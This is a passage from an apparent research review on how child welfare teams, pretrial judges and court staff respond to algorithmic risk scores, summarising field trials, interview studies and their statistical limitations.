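Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have required investigations at the highest scores, as Allegheny County does by default. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no score, but about 0.1 above when they had one (p = 0.070). Teams that saw the score apparently closed fewer of the dangerous cases that a mandatory rule would have sent to investigation, although they investigated no more of the children who scored 20.

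### Disparities that the trial could not settle

When teams had no score, Black, Hispanic and female children, and those from families receiving food assistance, experienced more later harm than other children. The estimated gaps were 55% to 82% smaller when teams had a score, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. The p-values ranged from 0.101 for girls to 0.546 for Black children, of whom there were only 170 in the trial. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for the four groups, but Grimon and Mills withdrew it after tracing it to an error in how they had used a statistics package.

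The results for investigations are stronger for Black children with below-median risk. Without a score, they were about 43 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-risk children. With a score, this gap almost disappeared, and the change was statistically significant, but some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The change was not significant for Black children when all risk levels were combined, or in the analysis that Grimon and Mills had preregistered, which used the full 20-point score instead of splitting it at the median.

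The algorithm-only rule would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did on their own. This calculation is more reliable than the one about harm because it requires only the children's scores and a fixed number of investigations. It does not show whether the extra investigations would have been justified.

### What teams said about the score

The trial's notes are too brief to show how a discussion unfolded. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, recorded soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The meetings covered 207 referrals, only some of which had a score, because the county had randomly chosen which teams could use the tool.

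Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral. They reviewed the family's records, read the new report and discussed what to do. They opened the score only after reaching an assessment, and were then supposed to consider it in their final decision. This procedure resembles the two-step experiments that researchers use to measure reliance.

When the score matched the team's view, workers accepted it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. After a decision to close a report, one worker said that the low score "makes sense". When the score was near the middle, workers disregarded it. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the chance of foster care at each score, which could have helped workers interpret a 12, but teams discussed only the score.

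When workers disagreed with the score, they usually explained why. They said it gave too much weight to old history or to factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. Some of these explanations were sound. In one case the family's only record was a drunk-driving charge, and a worker pointed out that the tool could not account for the parents' recent divorce and drinking. In four others, the team closed the report because the family was already seeing a social worker or a parent had been referred to a counsellor. Other explanations were mistaken, as when several workers attributed high scores to a parent's criminal record, which this tool did not use.

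A high score changed only two decisions. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, one member urged the others to reconsider because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said she was uncomfortable with closing it, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a joint investigation.

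Both changes began with one worker speaking up, which suggests that a team member who already has doubts can use a score to reopen a discussion the others consider finished. But a team can also persuade itself to ignore a useful warning, and the transcripts contain many more examples of colleagues helping one another find reasons to dismiss a score. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so they could not say which discussions led to good outcomes.

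The researchers found that workers did not object in principle to having a tool, treat it as a threat to their profession or try to keep it out of meetings. Workers followed the procedure and then mostly kept their original decisions. However, the tool was new, and the workers knew that they were being recorded for research.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores were associated with more investigations, and found that they were not (p = 0.72). They took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Grimon and Mills also found no association in a county where outcomes improved. Eiermann and colleagues cite a larger trial in Douglas County by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, in which teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases.

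### Scores in the morning only

The third county deployed its tool in December 2021. Because of a limitation in its computer system, teams meeting in the morning could see a score and teams meeting in the afternoon could not. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this accident to study the tool's effects. The full dataset has about 130,000 observations, each pairing a child with a referral, but the analyses of score availability use about 22,800. Vaithianathan's research centre developed the tools in the other two counties.

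Teams in this county can close a report, send it for an informal family assessment, or send it for a formal investigation, which can put a parent on a state register. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool modestly reduced screen-ins among lower-risk referrals and moved some of the remaining ones to informal assessment.

The paper compares referrals for which a score was available with those for which it was not. It also compares referrals for which teams used the tool with those for which they did not, but this comparison could be biased because teams may use the tool in different kinds of case. The table shows both sets of estimates for referrals in the "low" risk band, the second lowest of five, calculated by adding the relevant coefficients in the paper. The controls include the supervisor, the date, the allegation and who made the report.

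| Change for low-risk referrals, in percentage points | Available, no controls | Available, with controls | Used, no controls | Used, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | −5.0 | −4.0 | −14.1 | −9.1 |
| Formal investigation | −1.2 | +2.5 | −16.2 | −1.4 |
| Informal assessment | −3.8 | −6.5 | +2.1 | −7.7 |

For screen-ins, the estimates based on use are more than twice as large as those based on availability. In all three rows, the estimates based on use also change more when controls are added. The apparent move from formal investigation to informal assessment appears only in the third column. With controls, both use and availability of the tool are associated with fewer informal assessments. The paper does not report significance tests for these sums. In the "very low" band, the estimated effect of availability on screen-ins shrinks from −5.8 points to −3.7 with full controls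 and is no longer statistically significant, but the fall in informal assessments remains significant.

Some comparisons between referrals where teams used the tool and those where they didn't even change direction depending on which referrals are included. In one comparison, children were 3.2 percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years if the team had used the tool, while in another they were 5 percentage points more likely. The second comparison counts afternoon referrals as "not used", although afternoon teams had no score to use.

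The comparison based on availability is better in principle, but it also has a serious weakness. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although availability is associated with fewer screen-ins in the estimates above. Interpreting this gap requires knowing how mornings and afternoons differed before the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their method as comparing how morning and afternoon sessions changed over time, but they also write that this was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept them from separating the two in the earlier period. Their regression tables have no separate terms for morning sessions or for the period after the launch. The estimates could therefore reflect differences between morning and afternoon cases, or changes in the county over time, as well as the effect of the tool.

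They also argue that a policy based on the score would have done better than the teams, because the score predicted removals from home more accurately than the teams' decisions did. But the teams were not trying to predict removals, and an investigation can itself lead to a removal or help prevent one.

### Whether the effect fades

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool's effects were concentrated in the first months and then weakened, even though teams used it more over time. They give no estimates by period. They suggest that workers may have learned what they could from the tool, or may have kept opening it but paid less attention to it. The model may also have become less accurate as reporting changed after the pandemic.

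We can't tell from the study whether the measured effect disappeared because workers learned from the tool or because they stopped paying attention to it. If they learned from it, their decisions may have stayed better anyway. Staff signed up for sessions according to their own schedules, so a worker could take a lesson from a morning meeting into an afternoon one, which would shrink the difference between sessions. If workers stopped paying attention, the county would have lost the benefit.

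To check whether the effect faded, Grimon and Mills divided the children in their trial into four groups by date. The reduction in harm was similar in the first three groups and absent in the last. They attribute this to the short time left to observe the last group's hospital visits, which is plausible, but the data can't rule out a real decline. In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall racial gap in screening widened again in later years, but the reduction lasted among high-scoring referrals, where the default was to investigate. A rule like this may preserve an effect that fades when the score is optional, though it could also preserve a bad decision. Haim and Vaithianathan recommend considering such a rule.

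### How a score could help without visibly changing decisions

When teams saw the score may explain much of the contrast between the two Colorado counties. In Douglas County, teams saw it after they had reached an assessment, so it could help only if they changed their minds. In the trial county, someone looked up the score after the team had heard the allegation but before the main discussion. The score could influence a team there before it had decided anything, so even a full transcript might not show the score changing a decision. Nobody has tested this explanation by randomly varying when teams see the score.

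The studies also measured different outcomes. Grimon and Mills found no detectable effect on new reports to the agency or on removals from home. If they had used only the agency's records, as Haim and Vaithianathan did, they would have missed the improvement in hospital outcomes. The weak results in the third county therefore don't rule out a benefit to children there, but they aren't evidence of one.

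Changing a few decisions might also be enough to produce a large effect on severe harm. Two changes among at most 207 referrals is a rate of about 1% or more, and in the trial the share of children with the most severe harm fell by 0.9 percentage points. These figures come from different counties and count different things, so they cannot be compared directly, but a fall of that size does not require teams to change many decisions. The trial's result also depends heavily on a small number of children, and a repeat of the trial might find a smaller effect.

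How much the team itself contributed is less clear, because no study here compared a team with one person working alone. In the trial, the estimated benefits were somewhat greater in larger teams, but the differences in overall harm could have been due to chance, and the county did not assign team sizes at random.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors seem to have moved resources towards children with high scores. A score based on family history may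 be a better guide to who needs continuing help than to whether a new allegation needs a visit, but the two trials also differed in place and in who made the decision, so we cannot tell which difference mattered.

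## Judges who depart from pretrial risk recommendations

Unlike the Colorado teams, who discuss a report until everyone agrees, a judge at a first court hearing decides alone, often within minutes, whether a newly arrested person goes home or waits for trial in jail. Many American courts give the judge a pretrial risk assessment, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence before the case ends. Judges may override its recommendation, and often do. The evidence on whether they should is divided. In one city, most judges chose whom to release less accurately than the algorithm would have. But in a randomised trial elsewhere, following the algorithm's recommendations would have led to more mistakes than the judges made.

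### From a risk score to a release recommendation

Pretrial tools use a short list of facts, mostly about the defendant's age and record. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known, uses nine. It produces a six-level score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no warning about new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as how much misconduct the jurisdiction will tolerate, into one recommendation (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation is either a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or cash bail, which the defendant must pay to be released.

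New York City's Release Assessment predicts only whether a defendant will attend every court date. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) describes a scale from 0 to 25 on which a higher score means a better chance of attendance. A score of 19 or more always leads to a recommendation of release on recognizance, meaning release without bail or supervision. Between 12 and 18, the recommendation can depend on the charge. People facing violent felony charges need higher scores than others, although they are more likely to return to court. The higher requirement is based on the assumption that judges will want more certainty in those cases.

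The tools are moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools that found areas under the curve (AUCs) of 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. New York's tool reached 0.796 in a recent test. The tools also sort defendants into risk groups, and a defence lawyers' guide, NACDL's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, calls the cut-offs between these groups somewhat arbitrary.

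Judges also see information that the tools do not use. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, collected the reports that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city read before each hearing. In one report, the algorithm recommended release with regular visits to a pretrial officer. The defendant was homeless and faced a charge of endangering children. The officer noted a threat to the victim or the community and evidence of mental illness, and urged the judge to override the algorithm. Officers made such requests in about 8% of cases, nearly always for a harsher decision. Judges in this city generally decided from the report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes.

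### Kentucky's default of release

Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011 to reduce its jail population. The law made immediate release without a secured money bond the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could decide otherwise. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that if judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen from 63% to 100%. The actual rate rose to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

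The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did. Defendants could still get out after an override by paying bail, which probably explains why the overall release rate was so much higher than the median judge's rate of release without money bail.

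Stevenson and Doleac suggest that elections discourage judges from following the default. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely notice when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and jail populations fell sharply after the state adopted risk assessment as part of a comprehensive bail reform. Because New Jersey made other changes at the same time, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of appointing judges. The Kentucky figures also come from comparing the years before and after the law, so something else could have lowered release rates over that period.

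In *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, Copp, Blomberg and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in a large county in the southeastern United States. Detention did not become noticeably shorter after the county adopted the tool, largely because judges often made more punitive decisions than it recommended, particularly for Black and Latino defendants. These departures were also associated with more pretrial failure, which suggests that the added conditions did not improve outcomes.

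### New York City from 2021 to 2023

Goh and colleagues compared a risk tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 New York arraignments, the hearings at which judges first decide whether to release a defendant. The table shows how often the two agreed, excluding the 4% of cases in which the tool advised the judge to consider all options.

| Most serious charge | Cases with a release recommendation | Release recommendations followed | Recommendations against release followed |
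|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, when judges departed from the tool's recommendation, they were mostly stricter. When it recommended release in a violent felony case, they set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time and chose supervised release another 29%. They followed these release recommendations in 48% of assault cases and 11% of firearm and weapons cases.

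How often judges followed release recommendations varied most by borough in nonviolent felony cases. They followed 72% in the Bronx, 58% in Brooklyn, and between 39% and 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges also released more people against the tool's advice, so they were more lenient in general rather than more inclined to follow the tool. In violent felony cases, judges in every borough followed between 27% and 33% of release recommendations. In Queens, the rate for violent felonies dropped from 38% in 2021 to 27% in 2023.

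The tool recommended release for 78% of Black and 77% of white defendants facing violent felony charges, but judges followed those recommendations for only 26% of Black defendants, compared with 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, housing, borough and other factors, the gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 points to 9. Racial bias could explain some of the remaining gap, as could differences in the exact charges, because the researchers had only broad charge categories, one of which combined robbery with homicide and kidnapping.

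Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to past warrants, convictions and unstable housing, because the score already counts them. This does not quite follow, because the variables they list for their adjustment do not include the score. Among people recommended for release, those with an old warrant tend to have lower scores and a somewhat lower chance of returning to court, so judges who treat them more strictly may simply prefer a higher threshold for release. But a higher threshold cannot explain decisions about people with the maximum score of 25, who have a 96% chance of attending every court date. When the charge was a violent felony, judges released only 39% of them without conditions.

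Among released defendants who had a release recommendation and faced a violent felony charge, 92% attended every court date. The selective labels problem affects both this figure and the 96%. The study did not measure whether judges read the recommendations, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

### Overrides toward detention and overrides toward release

The direction of overrides was quite different in the mid-Atlantic city, where judges overrode the algorithm almost as often to release defendants as to detain them. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, but the algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases. Out of every 100 defendants, judges therefore detained about ten whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released about eight whom it recommended detaining, for an overall override rate of 18%.

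Some of the difference from New York comes from how the studies define a departure. Goh and colleagues count supervised release as a departure from a release recommendation, while Angelova and colleagues count anyone who gets out before trial, including on bail, as released. If only bail and detention counted as departures in New York, the override rate for release recommendations in violent felony cases would be 41% instead of 70%. In the mid-Atlantic city, a judge who sets bail expecting the defendant to pay will appear to have overridden the algorithm if the defendant cannot afford it.

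A court can observe how defendants behave when a judge releases them against the algorithm's advice, but not how those detained against its advice would have behaved if released. This is known as the selective labels problem. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or face a new arrest than those released in line with it. This confirms that the score predicts risk, but it doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes, because a judge may reasonably accept more risk than the algorithm's designers did.

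Judges probably underestimate some defendants' risk and overestimate others'. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others that compared judges' decisions with a machine learning model's predictions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The low adherence to recommendations in New York's violent felony cases fits the second pattern.

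### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues wanted to know whether overrides came from better predictions or worse ones. A simple comparison of misconduct rates cannot show this, since a judge who releases fewer people may have less misconduct just because she is strict. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

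effect of discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share.

Misconduct means missing court or being arrested for a new offence. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and 16% of those 80 commit misconduct. The researchers rank the same 100 defendants by risk score and take the 80 with the lowest scores. If 14% of that group would have committed misconduct, the judge's discretion added two percentage points to the misconduct rate. The difference would be zero if the judge had ranked defendants as the algorithm does and only used a different cutoff for release.

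The selective labels problem arises because some of the algorithm's 80 are people whom the judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues got around it by using the way the court assigned cases. Which of 62 judges a defendant saw depended on who was on shift, so judges working comparable shifts received similar defendants. The method works as follows:

1. Take all the defendants with scores up to some cut-off, such as everyone for whom the algorithm recommends release.
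2. For each judge, find the share of these defendants that she released and the misconduct rate among them.
3. Fit a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off had gone free.
4. Repeat for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate across the range of release rates that the judges had.

Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so little extrapolation was needed. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm would release and 14.7% for all defendants.

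Across 37,855 cases, the defendants judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than those the algorithm would have released at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but the standard error is 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

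The misconduct rate is calculated only among people who were released, which can make the results seem more favourable to release than they are. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would lower the rate from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number of incidents would still rise, from about 13 per 100 defendants, when judges released 83 of them, to about 15 if all 100 were released. The case for releasing more people therefore depends on whether freeing 17 more defendants is worth two more incidents. Using the algorithm's ranking is easier to justify, because it would prevent about 300 offences a year without changing the judges' release rates.

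### What distinguishes the better judges

The better judges here are all those whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This group is broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm, and some of its members may well have done worse than it. The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the others, and they were similar in experience, political affiliation, race and gender. Police work was the only background characteristic with a statistically significant association: former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

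Both groups of judges responded to the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. To test whether private information explained the difference in their performance, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from those inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. This suggests that private information helped the better judges and misled the others.

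The hearing reports suggest some ways the weaker judges went wrong. These judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with similar scores, and did particularly badly in those cases. The reports did not include defendants' finances, so these judges may have been wrong about who could pay.

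Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant before them. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while better judges' rates hardly changed after such cases. The extra detentions were mainly of people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and the misconduct rate did not fall noticeably.

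The differences in judges' performance appear to be more than luck. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the first predicted performance in the second. But persistent differences between judges do not prove that the best ones beat the algorithm, and the estimates are too noisy to identify reliably which judges beat it.

### What happens when judges follow recommendations more often

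In the RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who often follow release recommendations with judges who rarely do. They found that 15% of judges followed the recommendations less than 40% of the time and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict adherence, but the characteristics the researchers observed left about half of the variation unexplained.

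Judges with high adherence released more than three times as many defendants as those with low adherence, yet defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate. This comparison includes the people whom judges detained, so it avoids much of the selective labels problem. The result is more encouraging than the one from the mid-Atlantic city, where the expected effect of releasing everyone is a few more incidents. One possible reason the recidivism rates were equal is that the extra people released seldom reoffend. Another is that jail prevents some offences while it lasts but makes people more likely to offend afterwards.

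Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the low-adherence judges followed more recommendations, more people could go free with no effect on public safety. This assumes that those judges would get the same results as the judges who followed the tool more, who may differ in other ways, such as the conditions they attach to release. Recidivism also does not include missed court dates. The result is evidence only about overrides of recommendations to release.

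### The randomised trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County compared judges' decisions with and without a recommendation. The researchers calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case and randomly chose whether to show it to the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 arrests, and the percentages below come from their counts.

| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
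|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%. Without the comparison group, readers could easily mistake that figure for strong reliance on the tool, and adherence figures from New York and elsewhere could mislead in the same way. Recommendations made judges stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, so the use of cash bail barely changed. Recommendations may have more influence in other courts. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by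 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

The Dane County recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as a mistake if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have avoided misconduct on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then committed misconduct. The share of mistakes was the same with and without the tool. The tool changed few decisions, so it could do little to improve accuracy, and a trial of this size could miss a gain of two or three percentage points.

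An earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but some signs that the tool made judges more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who call the study the first randomised field trial of its kind, report that the later null result held across gender and race.

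Ben-Michael and colleagues also used their upper and lower bounds to estimate how the tool would have performed without the judges. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the tool, it would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who did not need it.

The Dane County study and Angelova and colleagues tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%. Requiring cash bail from someone with a 30% chance of missing court is a mistake seven times out of ten. If requiring bail unnecessarily counts the same as failing to require it when needed, a tool with a strict threshold can make more mistakes than a judge even if it ranks defendants better. Angelova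 and colleagues removed the effect of the threshold by holding the release rate constant. Their results support using the algorithm's ranking, while the Dane County results are a reason to distrust that tool's recommendations.

### The case for judicial discretion

One argument for discretion is that the law requires it. New York's statute requires judges to consider a long list of factors, some of which the Release Assessment leaves out. Amendments in 2022 gave more prominence to firearms history and serious harm, but they do not explain why adherence was so low, since judges followed 31% of release recommendations in violent felony cases in 2021 and 30% in 2023. The statute also requires judges to base the final decision on what will ensure the defendant's return to court, and it does not allow them to set bail because they think someone is dangerous. If judges set bail for safety reasons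 anyway, their overrides may reflect disagreement with the law more than poor predictions about attendance.

Judges may also have aims that a risk score does not capture. A judge might release a father with a moderately high score because his children would otherwise enter foster care. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem, and it makes the results of any comparison based on misconduct alone harder to interpret. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether weaker judges were pursuing something else:

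- When they weighted offences by their cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.
- When they looked separately at defendants grouped by race, age, education or severity of charge, at least 74% did worse in every group.
- Judges who were more accurate also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so weaker judges do not seem to have given up accuracy for racial fairness.

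These checks cannot detect every private reason for a decision, such as sympathy for a particular family. Estimates that rest on weaker assumptions about what judges want reflect less badly on judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan, using the same data as Kleinberg and others, concluded that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct.

Another argument for departing from the recommendations is that the tools are too crude or biased to follow. Arrest records partly reflect where police patrol, so a tool trained on them can overstate risk for people in heavily policed areas. A study that uses new arrests to judge the tool will have the same flaw. Missed court dates are less affected by this problem, and Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only those. Their algorithm was a simple points system, and replacing it with a machine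 learning model raised the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm from 90% to 95%. The argument is stronger against the thresholds used to turn risk scores into recommendations. Dane County's recommendations appear to have been too severe, and judges there were right to reject many of them.

The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city are the most direct evidence that discretion can help, because they seem to have found useful information that the algorithm lacked. But a court would struggle to give discretion only to them, since it couldn't identify them by their override rates or years of experience. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the algorithm include the information these judges use, and that all judges get regular feedback on the people they released who went on to commit misconduct. Judges would still learn nothing from this feedback about the people they had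 wrongly detained.

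## Court staff who avoid, select from or work around risk scores

Override rates like those from New York and Dane County show how often judges depart from a recommendation, but they don't show whether the judge read it or whether somebody changed it before it reached the courtroom. Researchers who interviewed court staff and watched hearings found that some judges never looked at the score, others cited it mainly when it suited them, and some pretrial officers, who prepare the assessments, adjusted the answers that produce a recommendation.

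### Leaving the score unread

The Stanford researcher Angèle Christin did fieldwork in four criminal courts, three American and one French, and interviewed judges, defence lawyers and probation officers. Many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk tools available to them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Christin writes that legal professionals limited the tools' influence in three ways: foot-dragging (delaying or avoiding their use), gaming and open critique.

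*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) compared a midsized criminal court with a large urban police department. Both groups resisted using the algorithms, but police officers were under more direct pressure to use them, while court professionals could ignore them without consequences.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) gives the most detailed account of judges ignoring a tool. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020 that adds up points for factors such as age, gender and prior convictions. If the total puts a defendant in the low-risk or high-risk group, the judge receives a form that says "Additional Information". This is a recommendation to seek more information, usually a presentence report on the defendant's circumstances, which might point to an alternative to prison. For everyone else, the form says "NA".

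Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool's launch. This support for the interview findings is useful because the commission had built the tool, while Pruss states in the paper that she takes part in campaigns against such technology.

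Judges most often said that the tool was not useful. They already had settled habits, with some ordering a report in every trial case, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half saw little value in the reports, which in many counties contained only what the judge could learn by talking to the defendant. The form also gave them little information because the commission had removed the risk score after years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias. Without the score, a judge could not tell whether "Additional Information" meant high risk or low.

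Others barely knew that the tool existed. All but two had some misconception about it, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe that their county used it. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training, but training might not have helped much if judges paid little attention to it. Another judge was attending a judicial education session by video during the interview with Pruss.

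Little of this behavior is algorithm aversion, because a judge who has never noticed a tool's output has not discounted it. Even a judge who self-described as a "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred a more detailed tool that the judge's county already used.

### Citing the score when it helps

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and observed one of the courts for 50 hours. In most of the observed hearings, the judge began by declaring that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges used the word "despite" when mentioning it and added a brief moral comment on the case.

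Many judges used scores to save time. One described running into court unprepared, opening a file and going straight to the number. Another paid attention only to very high or very low scores. Hotline workers in Allegheny County similarly disregarded mid-range scores.

Esthappan argues that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, though several of the most specific examples are of leniency. In one hearing, a public defender asked for release because the client's score was low. The judge interrupted and ordered detention because the case involved a gun with an extended magazine. The tool did not count weapons, so the judge may have been using relevant information that it lacked. The same judge described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Another judge admitted citing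 favourable scores to justify releasing people whom victims wanted locked up.

Esthappan's argument about incentives is stronger. Judges feared appearing in the newspaper after a release went wrong, which fits Stevenson and Doleac's point that voters punish lenient mistakes more than harsh ones. A judge therefore runs little political risk by detaining a defendant despite a low score, but one who releases a defendant despite a high score cannot cite the score in their defense if something goes wrong.

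Even judges who like a tool may not rely on it. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the Public Safety Assessment early. All the judges found some value in it, but the most enthusiastic tended to think that it confirmed decisions they had already reached and that it was more useful to less experienced colleagues.

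### Changing the recommendation before the judge sees it

For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work and visited eight jurisdictions. Twenty-six of the interviewees were supervisors or data analysts across 11 states. The other 48 worked in Virginia and included 29 pretrial officers or supervisors, 16 public defenders and one judge.

In Virginia, a pretrial officer usually interviews the defendant in jail, fills in the risk factors and gets a score. The software converts the score into a risk level, and a grid combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. The officer can formally override the recommendation, with written reasons, before the report goes to court.

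Officers also influence the result through the answers they enter. One told Riley that a defendant counted as employed if he worked at least 20 hours a week, whether or not he paid tax on the income. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. If a defendant's score is near a threshold, that difference could decide whether the tool recommends release. The state's definition of a history of drug abuse is also vague, since it includes treatment "in the past" without specifying how long ago.

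Some officers used this latitude on purpose. When a defendant was close to the line between a recommendation for release and one against it, one officer would "play with it and change it" to see whether different answers on employment or drug use altered the result. The officer said the result usually stayed the same. When it changed, the officer sometimes kept the more favourable answer if it seemed legitimate.

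Under state guidelines, officers should not override more than 15% of recommendations. Officers can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in the report, which may persuade the judge without adding to the override count. In another jurisdiction, which had no formal override, supervisors wrote narratives for judges to read with the assessment.

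Jail staff can prevent a defendant from getting a risk score. Virginia pretrial officers suspected that some guards avoided the trouble of arranging interviews by reporting that defendants had declined them, when nobody had asked. A public defender said courts held a note about non-cooperation against the client.

These practices make judges' override rates harder to interpret. If an officer's change to an answer switches the recommendation from detention to release, and the judge then releases the defendant, the record shows that the judge followed the tool.

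### Challenging the tool in court

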